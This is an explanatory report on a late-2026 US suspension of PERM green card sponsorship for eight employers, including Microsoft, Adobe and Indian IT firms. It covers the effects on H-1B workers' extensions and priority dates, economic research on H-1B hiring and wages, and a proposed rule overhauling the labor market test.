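A company that had just finished recruiting for one of these employees will probably have to start over. Recruitment is valid for only 180 days, and Chan Robles' *20 C.F.R. Subpart C* shows that the same limit applies to the workplace notice. A notice from October 7 will be too old by April 6, 2027, when the first 180 days of the suspension end.

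Employees with a certification but no petition still face the 180-day limit on using it, which is counted in calendar days under the regulation on FindLaw. If the department granted a certification on October 7, the company has until April 5, 2027, to use it. Before the order, a company that missed the deadline could apply for another certification, but these eight now can't. The Week wrote of Cognizant's suspension in September that it did not immediately affect workers with existing certifications.

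An approved petition gives much better protection, because the worker can usually keep the priority date even after moving to another employer. A Homeland Security rule quoted by Watson Immigration Law makes exceptions when the government revokes the approval for fraud, willful misrepresentation or material error, or because the labor certification was revoked or invalidated. The investigations are therefore a bigger threat to these employees than the suspension. If investigators proved that a company had lied on a PERM application, the worker named on it could lose a years-old priority date without having done anything wrong.

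Employees who have already applied for the green card itself can get a work permit while they wait. Since December 2025, USCIS has issued these permits for at most 18 months, down from five years, according to the law firm Vorys. The shorter limit is unrelated to the October order, but it means more renewals and more chances of a gap in permission to work.

The public data don't allow a reliable count of the people in each group. The eight companies have averaged roughly 6,000 certifications a year. At that pace, with reviews taking about 300 days, they would have had around 5,000 applications pending on October 8. The real number could be much lower because Microsoft may have filed few applications recently. McGowan reported that the department ruled on 3,161 Microsoft applications in fiscal 2025, but Adam Ali counted 23 filings in the 11 months after the 2025 layoffs. If his count is roughly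 right, few of Microsoft's applications were still pending in October, and most of the affected people at Microsoft would be those for whom it had not yet filed. Those people don't appear in the PERM records.

### The six-year limit

After six years in the United States, an H-1B worker normally has to spend a year abroad before getting another H-1B. Time on an L visa, which companies use to transfer staff from abroad, counts toward the six years. These rules are in section 214.2(h) of title 8 of the Code of Federal Regulations. NAFSA, an association of international educators, publishes a reference copy, *8 CFR 214.2(h)*.

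There are two main ways to stay longer:

- **One year at a time.** The worker qualifies if an employer filed a PERM application or an immigrant petition at least 365 days before the extension starts.
- **Up to three years at a time.** The worker needs an approved petition in one of the first three employment categories, and must be unable to get a green card yet because of the limit on visas for each country.

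People born in India and China can generally use the three-year extension, as LexisNexis (2022) explained. This extension has no 365-day requirement, so a quick approval can help someone whose PERM application was filed late. Workers can also use either extension with a new employer, even though a different company filed the original paperwork.

For an ordinary software engineer, both start with a PERM application. An employee one year into an H-1B has time to wait for one. In 2023, when Google had paused its PERM filings, immigration lawyer Davis Bae told Bloomberg Government that the pause was just an inconvenience for people at that stage. He was more worried about those further along. Google also kept pursuing the applications it had already filed, which the eight companies can't do.

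The October order does not affect H-1B extensions, but Cognizant's employees may face a separate problem getting them. In September, Inspector General D'Esposito wrote on X, "Cognizant. Cloudera. H1-B processing suspended", according to the Indian brokerage Upstox. USCIS decides H-1B petitions, so he may have meant the labor condition applications that the Labor Department certifies, which every H-1B extension requires. If the department has stopped certifying them for Cognizant, even an employee with an approved petition couldn't extend an H-1B there. It is unclear whether the department did anything beyond the PERM suspension.

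### Does a frozen application still count?

A suspended application almost certainly still counts toward a one-year extension. The 365 days run from the employer's filing date, whether or not anyone is working on the application. USCIS can keep granting extensions until the Labor Department makes a final decision to deny the application or "administratively or otherwise close" it, and a suspension does neither.

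Suppose Adobe filed for a designer on January 15, 2026. The application will be 365 days old on January 15, 2027, even though the department will not have worked on it since October. The designer could then renew the H-1B one year at a time for as long as the freeze lasts, but couldn't move on to a petition, which would secure the priority date and make three-year extensions available.

The designer also stays dependent on Adobe. McGowan reported that Doug Rand, who advised USCIS under President Biden, called the suspension "incoherent" for that reason.

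Bishop and Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft responds to Trump administration accusation that it abuses foreign worker programs*, reported only that the department wouldn't process the pending applications, not that it had rejected them. If the department denied an application, USCIS could grant no more extensions based on it once the denial became final. A denial isn't final while the employer can still appeal or an appeal is pending.

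Withdrawal, which Cloudera's settlement required for some applications, may be the greater danger. Withdrawing an application presumably closes it, so the worker would lose both the priority date and the basis for further one-year extensions. If one of the eight companies accepted similar terms, it could end its own case while harming employees who had no say in the agreement.

### An H-1B that runs out in February 2028

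Consider a Microsoft engineer whose six years end on February 29, 2028, and for whom the company hasn't filed. A one-year extension would have to start on March 1, 2028, so Microsoft must file the PERM application at least 365 days before then. Because 2028 is a leap year, the last day is March 2, 2027. (Microsoft can request the extension itself up to six months ahead, even before the 365 days are up, but that doesn't change the PERM deadline.)

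The first 180 days of the suspension run until April 6, 2027, which is five weeks too late for the engineer. If the department took applications again on April 7 and Microsoft filed that day, the extension could start on April 6, 2028. The engineer would be without H-1B status for 36 days and have to leave the country or switch to another status.

Time abroad can close this gap. Days outside the United States don't use up the six years, provided the absence lasted more than 24 hours. The employer can ask USCIS to add them back, using passport stamps or airline tickets as evidence. Assuming the February date doesn't already include any such days, the numbers work out like this:

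| Microsoft files the PERM application | One-year extension can start | Days abroad needed to avoid a gap |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2027 | March 1, 2028 | 0 |
| April 7, 2027 | April 6, 2028 | 36 |
| September 1, 2027 | August 31, 2028 | 183 |

An engineer who spent two weeks a year visiting family would have 84 days, which would move the filing deadline to May 25, 2027. That is late enough for an April filing but not for a September one. September is realistic if Microsoft waits for the suspension to end before it requests a wage determination and recruits, since those steps take four to five months. To file in April, the company would have to prepare during the suspension without knowing whether the department will extend it.

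An engineer born in India might not need to meet the 365-day rule, because Microsoft could request a three-year extension if USCIS approved the immigrant petition before the end of February 2028. At the recent average of 300 days, the department would decide a PERM application filed on April 7, 2027 around February 1, 2028. That would leave four weeks for the petition, which is probably only enough if Microsoft pays USCIS for faster handling. An audit of the PERM application would use up that time, and a company that has just been under investigation for fraud seems more likely than most to be audited.

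Someone who misses every deadline could still return later, because the one-year exception also covers former H-1B holders. The engineer could go abroad and come back once the application was 365 days old, if the department hadn't denied it by then. The gap would be 36 days, but it could last longer if the engineer needed an appointment at a consulate.

The first 180 days of suspension cause this problem for people whose six years end between about October 7, 2027 and April 4, 2028. These dates don't account for time abroad or the months of preparation. Anyone whose six years end sooner needed an application on file before the order. Each extra month of suspension extends the affected range by a month.

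### What a later priority date costs

Open Magazine's *Job in America, Green Card on Hold* (2026) described Indian workers facing questions about their jobs, immigration deadlines and plans to settle. Indian workers already had the longest wait. These are the cutoffs for November 2026 from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026), a table built from the State Department's bulletins. A worker can get a green card only if their priority date is earlier than the one shown.

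| Category | India | China | Most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | February 1, 2023 | August 1, 2023 | No queue |
| EB-2 | November 1, 2013 | October 1, 2021 | April 1, 2025 |
| EB-3 | January 22, 2014 | January 22, 2022 | June 15, 2024 |

India's cutoff dates stayed the same in December, and China's were nearly eight years ahead in both EB-2 and EB-3, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026).

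In December 2025 India's EB-2 cutoff was May 15, 2013, so it moved forward by 170 days in a year. At that pace, a worker whose priority date is 180 days later would wait a little over a year longer, and one who joins the queue in April 2027 would wait almost 29 years in total. These are rough estimates, because the cutoff depends on how many people filed in each period, how many gave up and how many visas other groups leave unused. It can also move backward, as it did for Indian EB-1 and EB-2 applicants in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis.

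For an Indian engineer who has just started, the extra year in the queue probably matters less than the delay in getting an approved petition, because the green card is decades away anyway. A PERM application leads to that petition, which lets the engineer renew an H-1B every three years and stay in the country while waiting.

The situation is different for someone near the front of the line. An engineer with an EB-2 priority date in early 2014 might be less than a year from a green card. If the government invalidated that engineer's certification because of the employer's fraud, and a new employer filed in 2027, the engineer's new priority date would be 13 years later.

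Some of these workers can already submit their green card applications. The State Department publishes a second, later set of cutoff dates for submitting them, and USCIS accepted those dates in November. For India, the cutoff was January 15, 2015 in both EB-2 and EB-3, according to EconoTimes' *India's EB-2 Cutoff Holds as November Visa Bulletin Advances Other Dates* (2026). A Microsoft employee with an approved petition and a 2014 priority date could therefore have applied that month despite the suspension.

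Delay has also become more harmful for people from most other countries. They had no EB-2 queue in August 2026, but by October they faced a cutoff of January 1, 2025. The cutoff moved forward three months in November, so losing a few months will probably add far less to their wait than to an Indian worker's.

### The ways out

The most obvious option for these workers is to change employers. An H-1B worker can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer files its own H-1B petition, and companies outside the order can still use PERM. A worker with an approved green card petition keeps their priority date, but the new employer has to run its own labor market test and file a new green card petition.

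Changing employers is a harder choice for a worker whose application is frozen. The new employer can use the frozen application to seek one-year H-1B extensions while the application stays open, but the priority date doesn't carry over, because only an approved petition preserves it. The old employer also has little reason to keep the application open for someone who has left.

Changing employers may not save time for the engineer with the February 2028 limit. An employer that hired the engineer in early December 2026 and started on the green card immediately would file in April or May 2027, about when Microsoft could file if the suspension ended on schedule. But the new employer's date wouldn't depend on an investigation. The new employer might also start later, because many companies want to know a person before they sponsor them.

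Fewer workers can use the categories that need no PERM, but those who qualify benefit more. Workers can petition for themselves in two of these categories, as KSL noted. An extraordinary ability petition would put an Indian engineer in the EB-1 queue, whose cutoff is more than nine years ahead of EB-2's. With a national interest waiver, the engineer would face the same long EB-2 queue as before, but approval would allow three-year H-1B extensions, which Microsoft could still file.

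The O-1, a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability, could also give more time to workers who meet its high standard. According to Bloomberg Government's *Immigrant Visa Pause Tests Employers, but Some Doors Remain Open*, it has no annual cap or fixed maximum stay and can help workers remain in the country when an H-1B is running out.

Large companies can also move people to an office abroad, where their time doesn't count toward the six-year H-1B limit. This works best before they reach the limit. An engineer who leaves with eight months remaining can return for those eight months without going through the annual lottery again, while one who has used all six years has no H-1B time left. After a full year abroad, either could seek a new six-year period, but would normally need to be selected in the lottery.

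The courts have blocked the $100,000 H-1B fee, but if the government revived it, returning to the United States could become expensive. In January, Dickinson Wright's *2026 H-1B Employer Punch List* advised employers to check whether a worker already had an H-1B visa or was in the country when the fee took effect on September 21, 2025. Engineers who were already working in the United States that day may therefore be less likely to face the fee than recent arrivals.

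Some married workers can switch to an H-4, the visa for spouses of H-1B holders, if their spouse has H-1B time left. Certain H-4 holders can get permission to work, Bloomberg Government reported in 2023. But by January 2026, the law firm Dickinson Wright was warning that rule changes had affected how they could extend that permission, so an engineer who switched might be able to stay in the country but not keep the job.

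## Will blocking green cards lead companies to hire more Americans?

The suspension will probably not lead the eight companies to hire many more Americans. The best studies found that when companies couldn't get the H-1B workers they wanted, they hired few or no extra US-born graduates, and multinationals hired more people abroad. Nobody seems to have studied a green card block on a handful of companies, so this research is only a rough guide to what these eight will do.

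### The administration's reasoning

Vance told Microsoft "you've got to hire great American workers", KSL reported. The order could lead it to do so. Because Microsoft can't sponsor more employees for green cards, foreign engineers have less reason to join or stay, and the company could fill the resulting vacancies with Americans.

The loss of sponsorship probably deters foreign engineers. Many people overseas take an American job largely because it can lead to permanent residence. Ahmet Gulek of Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab expects that without sponsorship some will leave and others will never come.

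The last step is the weakest. If an engineer stays at Microsoft on an H-1B without green card sponsorship, no job opens. If the engineer leaves, Microsoft could hire an American, but it could also hire someone in Canada or India, or leave the job empty. In the Reuters report that KSL published, Chad Sparber of Colgate University said that foreign workers whom the United States keeps out will "certainly compete with Americans by working abroad".

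The order also leaves other employers free to hire the same people. For-profit companies can bring in 85,000 new H-1B workers a year, while an average of 450,000 people enter the annual lottery, according to *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas 2026). If the eight companies enter fewer candidates, other employers will get those places. Green cards work much the same way, because the yearly supply is limited and there is a queue. The order may therefore affect which companies employ foreign engineers more than how many work in the United States.

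### What companies did when they lost the H-1B lottery

The H-1B lottery lets researchers compare companies that won visas with companies that applied and lost. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) does this for about 2,750 employers in the lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007. Each extra visa a company won reduced its number of other workers by about 1.5. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be 1, and the paper's other methods gave estimates between 0.7 and 1.5.

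This is the best evidence for Vance's view, because it means companies could usually find someone else. Doran and colleagues also found no meaningful increase in patents. They found weaker evidence that the visas raised profits and lowered average pay.

But the workers who lost out were often immigrants too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025), the drop in other workers came from people born abroad rather than from the US-born. Doran and colleagues wrote only that at least some of these workers may have been non-citizens. People born abroad also include naturalized citizens and green card holders, who count as US workers under the PERM rules, so some of those who lost out may have been people the labor market test is supposed to protect.

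*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) had better data on who got the jobs, because it used Census Bureau records that include each worker's country of birth. It studied about 20,000 companies in the 2007 lottery. Each win added 0.83 workers to a company's total staff, including about 0.3 foreign-born graduates and 0.1 US-born graduates. Most of the rest had no degree.

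The researchers point out that these results can also be read as the effect of losing a visa. A company that lost one had 0.83 fewer workers than if it had won, and it didn't hire noticeably more US-born graduates to make up for it. The 0.1 figure is too small to distinguish from zero. At the end of the 95 percent range most favorable to the administration, 100 lost visas would have led to about nine more jobs for US-born graduates.

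The two studies disagree about total employment, and each has a weakness. Doran and colleagues could use only the applications that arrived on the day the visas ran out, so they studied fewer companies, most of which had already secured other H-1B workers that year. The government kept no record of which companies lost in 2007, so Mahajan and colleagues had to infer this from labor condition applications. Employers filed about 1.6 of those applications for every H-1B petition, and Doran and colleagues warned that this mismatch could badly bias such estimates.

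Mahajan and colleagues then checked their results against the 2020 lotteries, for which they had direct records of winners and losers. They again found no significant gain or loss for US-born workers. Because their study includes this check and data on workers' birthplace, it is the better guide to what happens to Americans.

Their results don't support the technology industry's larger claims either. In 2008 Bill Gates told Congress that Microsoft added four employees, on average, for every H-1B worker it hired. Mahajan and colleagues found that even companies with fewer than ten employees grew by only about one person per visa, and that large companies grew by much less.

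### The Americans who may lose out

Although the average effect in the same study was small, young US-born graduates who had been at a company for several years earned 5 percent less after it won the H-1B lottery and were 3.6 percent more likely to leave. The Congressional Research Service describes this group as people aged 40 or under with at least three years at the company. A 35-year-old American engineer might therefore have good reason to see H-1B colleagues as competitors.

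Newer graduates at the same companies earned 4 to 5 percent more, whether or not they were born in the United States, and workers without degrees earned 3 percent more. Most existing employees gained. But the pay results come from small companies, so they may not apply to one as large as Microsoft.

A comparison between companies also can't measure the effect on American programmers in general. If hundreds of companies hire from abroad, pay could fall across the whole occupation, both at companies that won the visa lottery and at those that lost. Doran and colleagues cite 2015 simulations by Bound and colleagues in which access to foreign computer scientists reduced Americans' employment and wages in the field while raising total output. That is a serious argument for admitting fewer foreign programmers, but a much weaker one for this order, which mostly sends them to other employers.

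### Moving the work abroad

Multinational companies can hire abroad instead, an option that most companies in the lottery studies lacked. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2020) linked visa records to data on US multinationals' overseas operations. For each visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad. The most international companies hired 0.9, replacing nearly every missing worker with someone in another country.

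After the H-1B cap fell in 2004, companies that depended heavily on skilled foreign workers increased their overseas staff by 27 percent more than other multinationals did, according to the NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). The new jobs were mainly in China, India and Canada, and the effect was largest in research and development.

All eight suspended companies are multinationals, compared with only 11 percent of the employers that Doran and colleagues studied, so Glennon's results are more relevant to Microsoft and Adobe than the lottery studies are. The other six mostly fall outside her data because they aren't American, but they may find it even easier to move work, since they already do much of it in India.

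None of the eight appears to have announced that it will move work abroad because of the order. But companies have reason to keep quiet about such plans, because the administration has been pressing them to keep jobs in the United States. Dowerah (2026), in *US Green Card Freeze*, predicted that the order could speed up India's growth as an engineering hub.

### Would the companies keep workers on temporary visas?

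A company may gain from employing people who are waiting for a green card, because these workers find it harder to leave. Borjas calculated that 9.4 percent of H-1B workers changed jobs in fiscal 2024, compared with 20 to 25 percent of similarly educated workers. The actual gap is probably smaller, because some of the figures in the comparison count layoffs and other departures as well as moves to a new employer.

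Hunt (2017), in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, found that people on temporary visas change jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans. But applying for permanent residence reduces their moves by about 20 percent. Wang (2021), in *US Permanent Residency, Job Mobility, and Earnings*, found that job changes jumped as soon as workers got their green cards, and estimated that the tie to a sponsor had reduced men's earnings by 4.7 percent.

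The effect may be larger where the law ties workers more tightly to their employers. *The Labor Market Return to Permanent Residency* examines Canada, where many temporary workers can work for only one employer. When they became permanent residents, their rate of job switching rose by 21.7 percentage points, and three years later they were earning 5.7 percent more.

The closest thing to an experiment with US green cards happened by accident in October 2005. Until then, Indian and Chinese workers could submit their final green card application while they waited for a visa number, and 180 days later they could move to a similar job without losing their place. A change to the immigration service's computer processes then made them wait years before they could submit that application. *Labor Mobility, Entrepreneurship, & Firm Monopsony* (Gupta, 2022) studied the change using LinkedIn profiles.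 Because the total time to a green card stayed the same, Gupta could isolate the effect of being tied to a sponsor for longer.

Compared with other immigrants, Indian and Chinese workers moved between companies 8 percent less often and were promoted 13 percent less often. Their moves to startups fell by 15 to 20 percent. Established companies with Indian and Chinese employees gained an extra $28.7 billion in stock market value within ten days, or about $104,000 per affected employee, which suggests that investors expected these companies to benefit. The results on moves and promotions are more reliable than the dollar figure because other news could have affected share prices during those ten days.

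Microsoft might benefit in the same way if the October 2026 order simply made everyone wait longer, but the order affects two groups of employees differently. Employees with frozen applications may stay because leaving means giving up their filing dates. Those without applications have no filing date to lose, and Google or Amazon can offer them the sponsorship that Microsoft can't, so Microsoft's hold over them weakens.

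Departures like these would create the vacancies that Vance wants Americans to fill, but not necessarily more jobs for Americans overall. Suppose Google hires an Indian engineer away from Microsoft, and Microsoft replaces the engineer with an American whom Google would otherwise have hired. Microsoft then employs one more American, but the total number of Americans with jobs hasn't changed.

### Do companies save money on H-1B workers?

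A company that hires foreigners mainly because they are cheaper will be reluctant to give them up. The strongest recent evidence that they are cheaper comes from Borjas, a Harvard economist. He compared the salaries on H-1B petitions from fiscal 2021 to 2024 with those of US-born workers of the same age, sex and education in the same occupation, industry and metropolitan area. The H-1B workers earned about 15 percent less, which would save an employer more than $100,000 per worker over six years. Borjas also cites a 2020 Economic Policy Institute report by Costa and Hira that put the difference at 20 to 40 percent.

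Other economists using the same data got different answers. The economists He and Ozimek found that the gap was one-third as large as Borjas had reported, and that older H-1B workers earned less than similar Americans while younger ones earned more. They also noted that Borjas had worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers and argued for a visa fee based on his estimate. Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, found that H-1B workers earned about 6 percent more than comparable Americans.

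Part of the dispute is about inflation, because the H-1B salaries and the survey data on Americans cover slightly different months, when prices were rising quickly. Borjas argued in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available* that his critics had matched the wrong years. Another issue is seniority, because an H-1B petition gives a starting salary, while many of the Americans had been in their jobs for years. Borjas allowed for this and still found a wage gap of 12.6 percent.

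He has a good case on the dates. But the average is too uncertain to support much policy, because reasonable-looking choices can change it from a 15 percent penalty to a 6 percent premium.

The differences between employers are more informative, because errors in the dates would affect all of them in roughly the same way. Borjas found almost no pay gap between H-1B workers and comparable Americans at Google and IBM, while Amazon and Meta paid their H-1B workers considerably more. At Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro and HCL, all of which are under suspension, H-1B workers earned less, with a gap of more than 35 percent at Wipro. Google's engineers may be more skilled, which would explain some of the difference, but a gap as large as Wipro's deserves an investigation.

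If Borjas is right about the savings, the order may do little to change hiring at these companies. He calculated that even a visa fee above $100,000 might not reduce employers' demand for H-1B workers by much. The order is a smaller burden than such a fee because the companies can still hire workers on temporary visas and, according to Nasscom, sponsor relatively few people for green cards.

### From H-1B limits to a green card block

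The order will probably affect hiring more slowly than the H-1B research suggests. A company that loses the H-1B lottery immediately has to do without the new worker. The workers affected by the order usually already work for the company and may have years left on their H-1Bs. Many will leave only when that time runs out or another employer offers to sponsor them.

The same delay makes offshoring less likely at first. When the government refuses a visa to someone in Bangalore, the company can often hire that person there. Moving an engineer who has a home and children in Seattle is harder, and companies are unlikely to open a new office abroad because of a suspension that might end in April. Glennon's findings become more relevant the longer the suspension lasts.

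As a rough illustration, suppose the order permanently blocks 6,000 sponsorships a year, about the eight companies' average since 2009, and all 6,000 workers leave. If the H-1B results carried over exactly, the companies would hire between 2,400 and 5,400 people abroad. In the most favorable case from Mahajan and colleagues, they would also hire about 540 more US-born graduates, but in the study's central estimate, those graduates would lose 600 jobs.

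These numbers are not forecasts, because many of the 6,000 would stay and Mahajan and colleagues studied mostly far smaller companies. Total employment changed much less at the large companies in their study, probably because those companies could find other workers more easily. That makes Microsoft less likely to leave jobs empty, but it doesn't show whether the replacements would be Americans.

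The order could also work through political pressure, which the lottery studies can't measure. Vance has tied Microsoft's return to its hiring of Americans, so the company might hire more of them to end the suspension. Other companies might do the same to avoid being suspended.

### Two kinds of company

Microsoft and Adobe employ engineers to build their own products, and an engineer who has worked on the same software for five years is hard to replace. The companies sponsor green cards partly to keep these engineers. The main business risk is losing experienced staff to competitors that can still sponsor them.

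The companies could respond by paying more, sponsoring people in categories that don't require PERM, or transferring them abroad. They could also recruit more Americans, particularly for junior jobs, where they would lose less knowledge of the product.

Ken Mahoney, who runs an investment firm, said in a Reuters report published by The Korea Times that the immediate financial cost to large technology companies may be limited, but that the later harm to innovation and competitiveness could be much greater. Research on innovation is divided. Earlier studies of American cities found that more H-1B workers led to more patents, while Doran and colleagues found little or no effect at individual companies.

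The IT services companies need people who can move between clients' projects, and a temporary visa is usually enough for that. *US Green-card freeze tests Indian IT yet again* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reported that Tata filed fewer than ten PERM applications in two years. Blocking so few applications could hardly create more than a handful of jobs for Americans at Tata.

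The Pioneer said in an editorial that the damage to Indian IT companies was smaller than the headlines suggested. Their shares rose the day after the announcement, although Tata's quarterly results helped. The Pioneer expected individual engineers to suffer more, and predicted that many would change employers and some would return to India.

Tata plans to hire 15,000 Americans over five years, or about 3,000 a year. It is hard to tell whether that is an increase without knowing how many Americans Tata would have hired anyway. The order is unlikely to have prompted the plan, since Tata was already describing it within a day of the order. Cognizant had promised to hire American graduates before its suspension.

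### AI and other reasons for hiring to change

If the eight companies hire more or fewer Americans in 2027, the order may not be the cause. AI tools can now do much of the programming that companies used to give to junior engineers. These tools may have contributed to recent layoffs and to weak hiring for office jobs, and they affect both Americans and foreigners. If Microsoft needs fewer engineers, it could lose hundreds of H-1B workers without replacing any of them.

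AI also makes some foreign workers more valuable. But the most accomplished AI researchers are more likely than ordinary software engineers to qualify for green cards that don't require PERM, so the order should be less of an obstacle to recruiting them.

To separate the effect of the order from that of AI, a researcher could compare Microsoft and Adobe with Google, Amazon and Meta, which use similar technology and can still sponsor workers for green cards. Wipro and Infosys would need a different comparison, perhaps with Tech Mahindra, an Indian services company that isn't on the list. Engineers who leave the suspended companies may go to these competitors, which would distort both comparisons. Microsoft's 4,800 job cuts and its buyout offers would also affect the result.

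## How would the proposed rule change green card sponsorship?

The rule the Labor Department proposed on November 17, 2026 would make every employer advertise for longer and send the department its recruitment records. It would also bar a company for two years from sponsoring anyone in an occupation and area where it had laid people off. For a company that cuts staff often, the rule could do more harm than a suspension that ends in April.

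The proposal (91 FR 73916 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal) has no legal force yet. Employers still file under the current regulations, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to LawFuel's press release *Labor Department Proposes to Rebuild the PERM Labor Market Test* (2026). The department could then issue a final rule, change the proposal or drop it.

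Officials were working on the rule before the October suspensions. Ma (2026), in *DOL Plans First PERM Rule Overhaul Since 2004*, reported that in July the department was planning its first overhaul of the recruitment rules since 2004, and that it sent a draft to the White House for review on September 14.

These are the main changes:

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of recruitment | A 30-day job order and two Sunday advertisements, among other steps | At least 90 calendar days for specified steps |
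| Choice of methods | For jobs that need a degree, three more methods from a list of ten | One required set of steps for all occupations |
| Records | The employer keeps them in case of an audit | The employer files them with the application, including every US applicant's résumé |
| Layoff in the same occupation and area | For six months, the employer must notify and consider the people it laid off | No certification for two years |
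| Nurses, physical therapists and people of exceptional ability | No labor market test | The ordinary test |

### A longer search

The 90 days are a minimum. An employer that routinely advertised comparable jobs for longer in the previous year would have to advertise the PERM job for longer too, according to IANS's *US proposes tougher green-card hiring checks* (2026). If Adobe usually left its engineering jobs open for 120 days, it couldn't close a comparable PERM job after 90.

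Recruitment now takes at least 60 days, including a 30-day wait between the end of the job order and filing. If the department keeps that wait, the minimum would double to 120 days, and the worker would get a priority date two months later than under the current rule. For someone born in India, that delay would add roughly four months to the wait for a green card if the EB-2 queue kept moving at the past year's pace.

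The longer search could also leave companies less time to file. Recruitment currently expires after 180 days. If that limit stays, a company that needs 120 days to recruit would have 60 left to review the last applicants and file.

A single set of steps would stop employers from choosing the methods least likely to attract applicants, such as OpenAI's late-night radio advertisements. But the same steps would also apply to employers who hire very different kinds of workers, such as fast food restaurants, which currently need only the job order and the Sunday advertisements.

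Tying the required recruitment steps to an employer's usual advertising would bring PERM closer to what the Justice Department has demanded in its discrimination cases, which could make it easier for a company to satisfy both departments. But the company would usually still be advertising a job that someone already holds. More than 57 percent of PERM applications in fiscal 2024 were for people who held H-1B status, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Yet Another Rule Proposal Department of Labor Proposes Prevailing Wage Increases*.

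The proposal would also prohibit employers from tailoring jobs to foreign workers, according to The New Indian Express' *US proposes stricter green card rules, longer hiring process for foreign workers* (2026). The current rules already restrict this by requiring employers to state their actual minimum requirements. A ban could give the department a simpler reason to deny an application whose requirements match one person's résumé. It could also lead to denials for honest employers, since someone who has done a job for five years will naturally fit its description.

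### Sending in the résumés

At present the department sees an employer's recruitment records only if it asks for them, and in 2026 it rarely asked. Under the proposal, employers would have to send in those records. An analyst could then compare each rejected applicant's résumé with the job requirements, and see whether the employer had turned away a qualified American, before approving the filing.

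That would make some kinds of fraud much riskier, but it wouldn't expose a search that kept applicants away. Cloudera's email address rejected all outside résumés, so its file would have contained none. A company that advertised honestly and heard from nobody could have produced the same file. To suspect a problem, an analyst would have to notice that several well-paid jobs at one company had attracted no applicants.

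The department would also need staff to read the files. It estimates that employers file an average of 108,786 PERM applications a year, LawFuel reported. If analysts spent one extra hour on each, the work would take about 52 full-time employees, assuming 2,080 working hours a year. Reviews already took an average of 315 days in the three months to October 31, according to *Green card overhaul raises alarm for hospitals recruiting foreign nurses* (Rahman, 2026). Without more staff, the department would either take longer to review applications or leave many of the résumés unread.

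Even unread files would have some value, because each employer would have to commit to one account of its search before any investigation began. Investigators could also later look for patterns across thousands of applications without first demanding the papers from each company.

### A layoff in Seattle

Suppose a company lays off software engineers in the Seattle area on July 15, 2026, and wants to sponsor another software engineer there. If the two years run back from the filing date, the rules compare like this:

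| When the company files | Under the current rule | If the proposed bar applied |
|---|---|---|
| By January 15, 2027 | It must notify and consider the engineers it laid off | No certification |
| January 16, 2027 to July 15, 2028 | Ordinary labor market test | No certification |
| After July 15, 2028 | Ordinary labor market test | New labor market test |

A company can easily wait out its current duty to contact the engineers it laid off. Getting a wage determination and recruiting takes four to five months, so a company that started on the day of the layoffs would be ready to file in November or December. If it waited another month or two, it could file without contacting any of the laid-off engineers.

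Under the proposal, even a company that wrote to every engineer it had laid off and found none available would have to wait until July 2028, unless the final rule made an exception for employers that offer the jobs back. In the meantime, it could still sponsor an accountant in Seattle or a software engineer in a city where it had made no cuts. As LawFuel describes it, the bar covers layoffs in the same occupation, while the current duty also extends to related ones.

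Nobody knows when the rule will take effect, and by then the July 2026 layoffs may be too old to trigger the bar. The Department of Labor proposed the present system on May 6, 2002, and employers began using it almost three years later. At that pace, the new rule would take effect in the autumn of 2029, more than a year after the layoffs stopped counting. If it took effect on January 1, 2028 and counted earlier layoffs, the company would be unable to file for about six and a half months. Until the new rule takes effect, the company can file under the current rule, and employers that have recently cut staff have good reason to file quickly.

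Once the rule was in force, repeated layoffs would restrict sponsorship the most. A company that laid off some Seattle software engineers every other summer might never be able to sponsor one there. The six-year limit on the H-1B makes this worse, because it normally leaves an employer only about five years to file, and a single layoff would block filing for two of them.

The bar would probably have blocked most of Microsoft's applications decided in fiscal 2026, because the company disclosed recent layoffs in 86 percent of them. Some of those layoffs were probably in related occupations, which the bar wouldn't cover, but its two-year period would also include older layoffs that Microsoft didn't have to disclose.

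### Is the layoff bar fair?

Of all the measures in the proposal, the bar most directly addresses Vice President Vance's complaint that companies dismiss Americans while sponsoring foreigners. If a company has just laid off software engineers in Seattle, it is reasonable to doubt its claim that none are available. A fixed period is also easy to enforce, because the department would need only the dates, places and occupations of the layoffs and would not have to judge whether the company had really considered its former staff.

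The two-year ban would apply even when no qualified US worker was available. Many of the engineers dismissed in July 2026 will have found other work long before July 2028. Immigration law makes sponsorship depend on whether a qualified US worker is available for the job, and employers could argue in court that the department can't replace that test with a fixed ban. The department would probably answer that a recent layoff is good evidence of available workers, which is convincing in the first few months after the layoff but much less so near the end of the two years.

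The bar might also affect layoffs more than hiring. A company could offer buyouts, which don't count as layoffs under the current definition. It could make its cuts in cities where it sponsors few people, or move the foreign engineer's job to a city with no recent layoffs. Or it might keep some Americans it would otherwise have dismissed so that it could still sponsor foreign workers it values, which the administration would consider a success.

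The proposal would also protect laid-off workers when staffing companies are involved, according to IANS. The current duty applies only to layoffs by the employer that files the application. If a bank dismisses its programmers and gives their work to an IT services company, the services company does not have to notify them when it sponsors an engineer for the project, because it did not lay them off. The change could affect the six services companies under suspension, although at least the Indian ones sponsor few workers for green cards.

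Even the milder duty to notify former workers has caused disputes, including Microsoft's 2013 cases before the department's appeals board. The regulation doesn't prescribe how an employer must notify former workers, but its requirement to notify them of "the job opportunity involved in the application" favors a separate notice for each job. That is simple enough for a small company, but a company that had laid off 1,000 engineers and wanted to file 200 applications for similar jobs might have to send 200,000 notices. Sending each former employee one letter with an invitation to watch the careers page would be far cheaper, but it would leave them to find the openings themselves.

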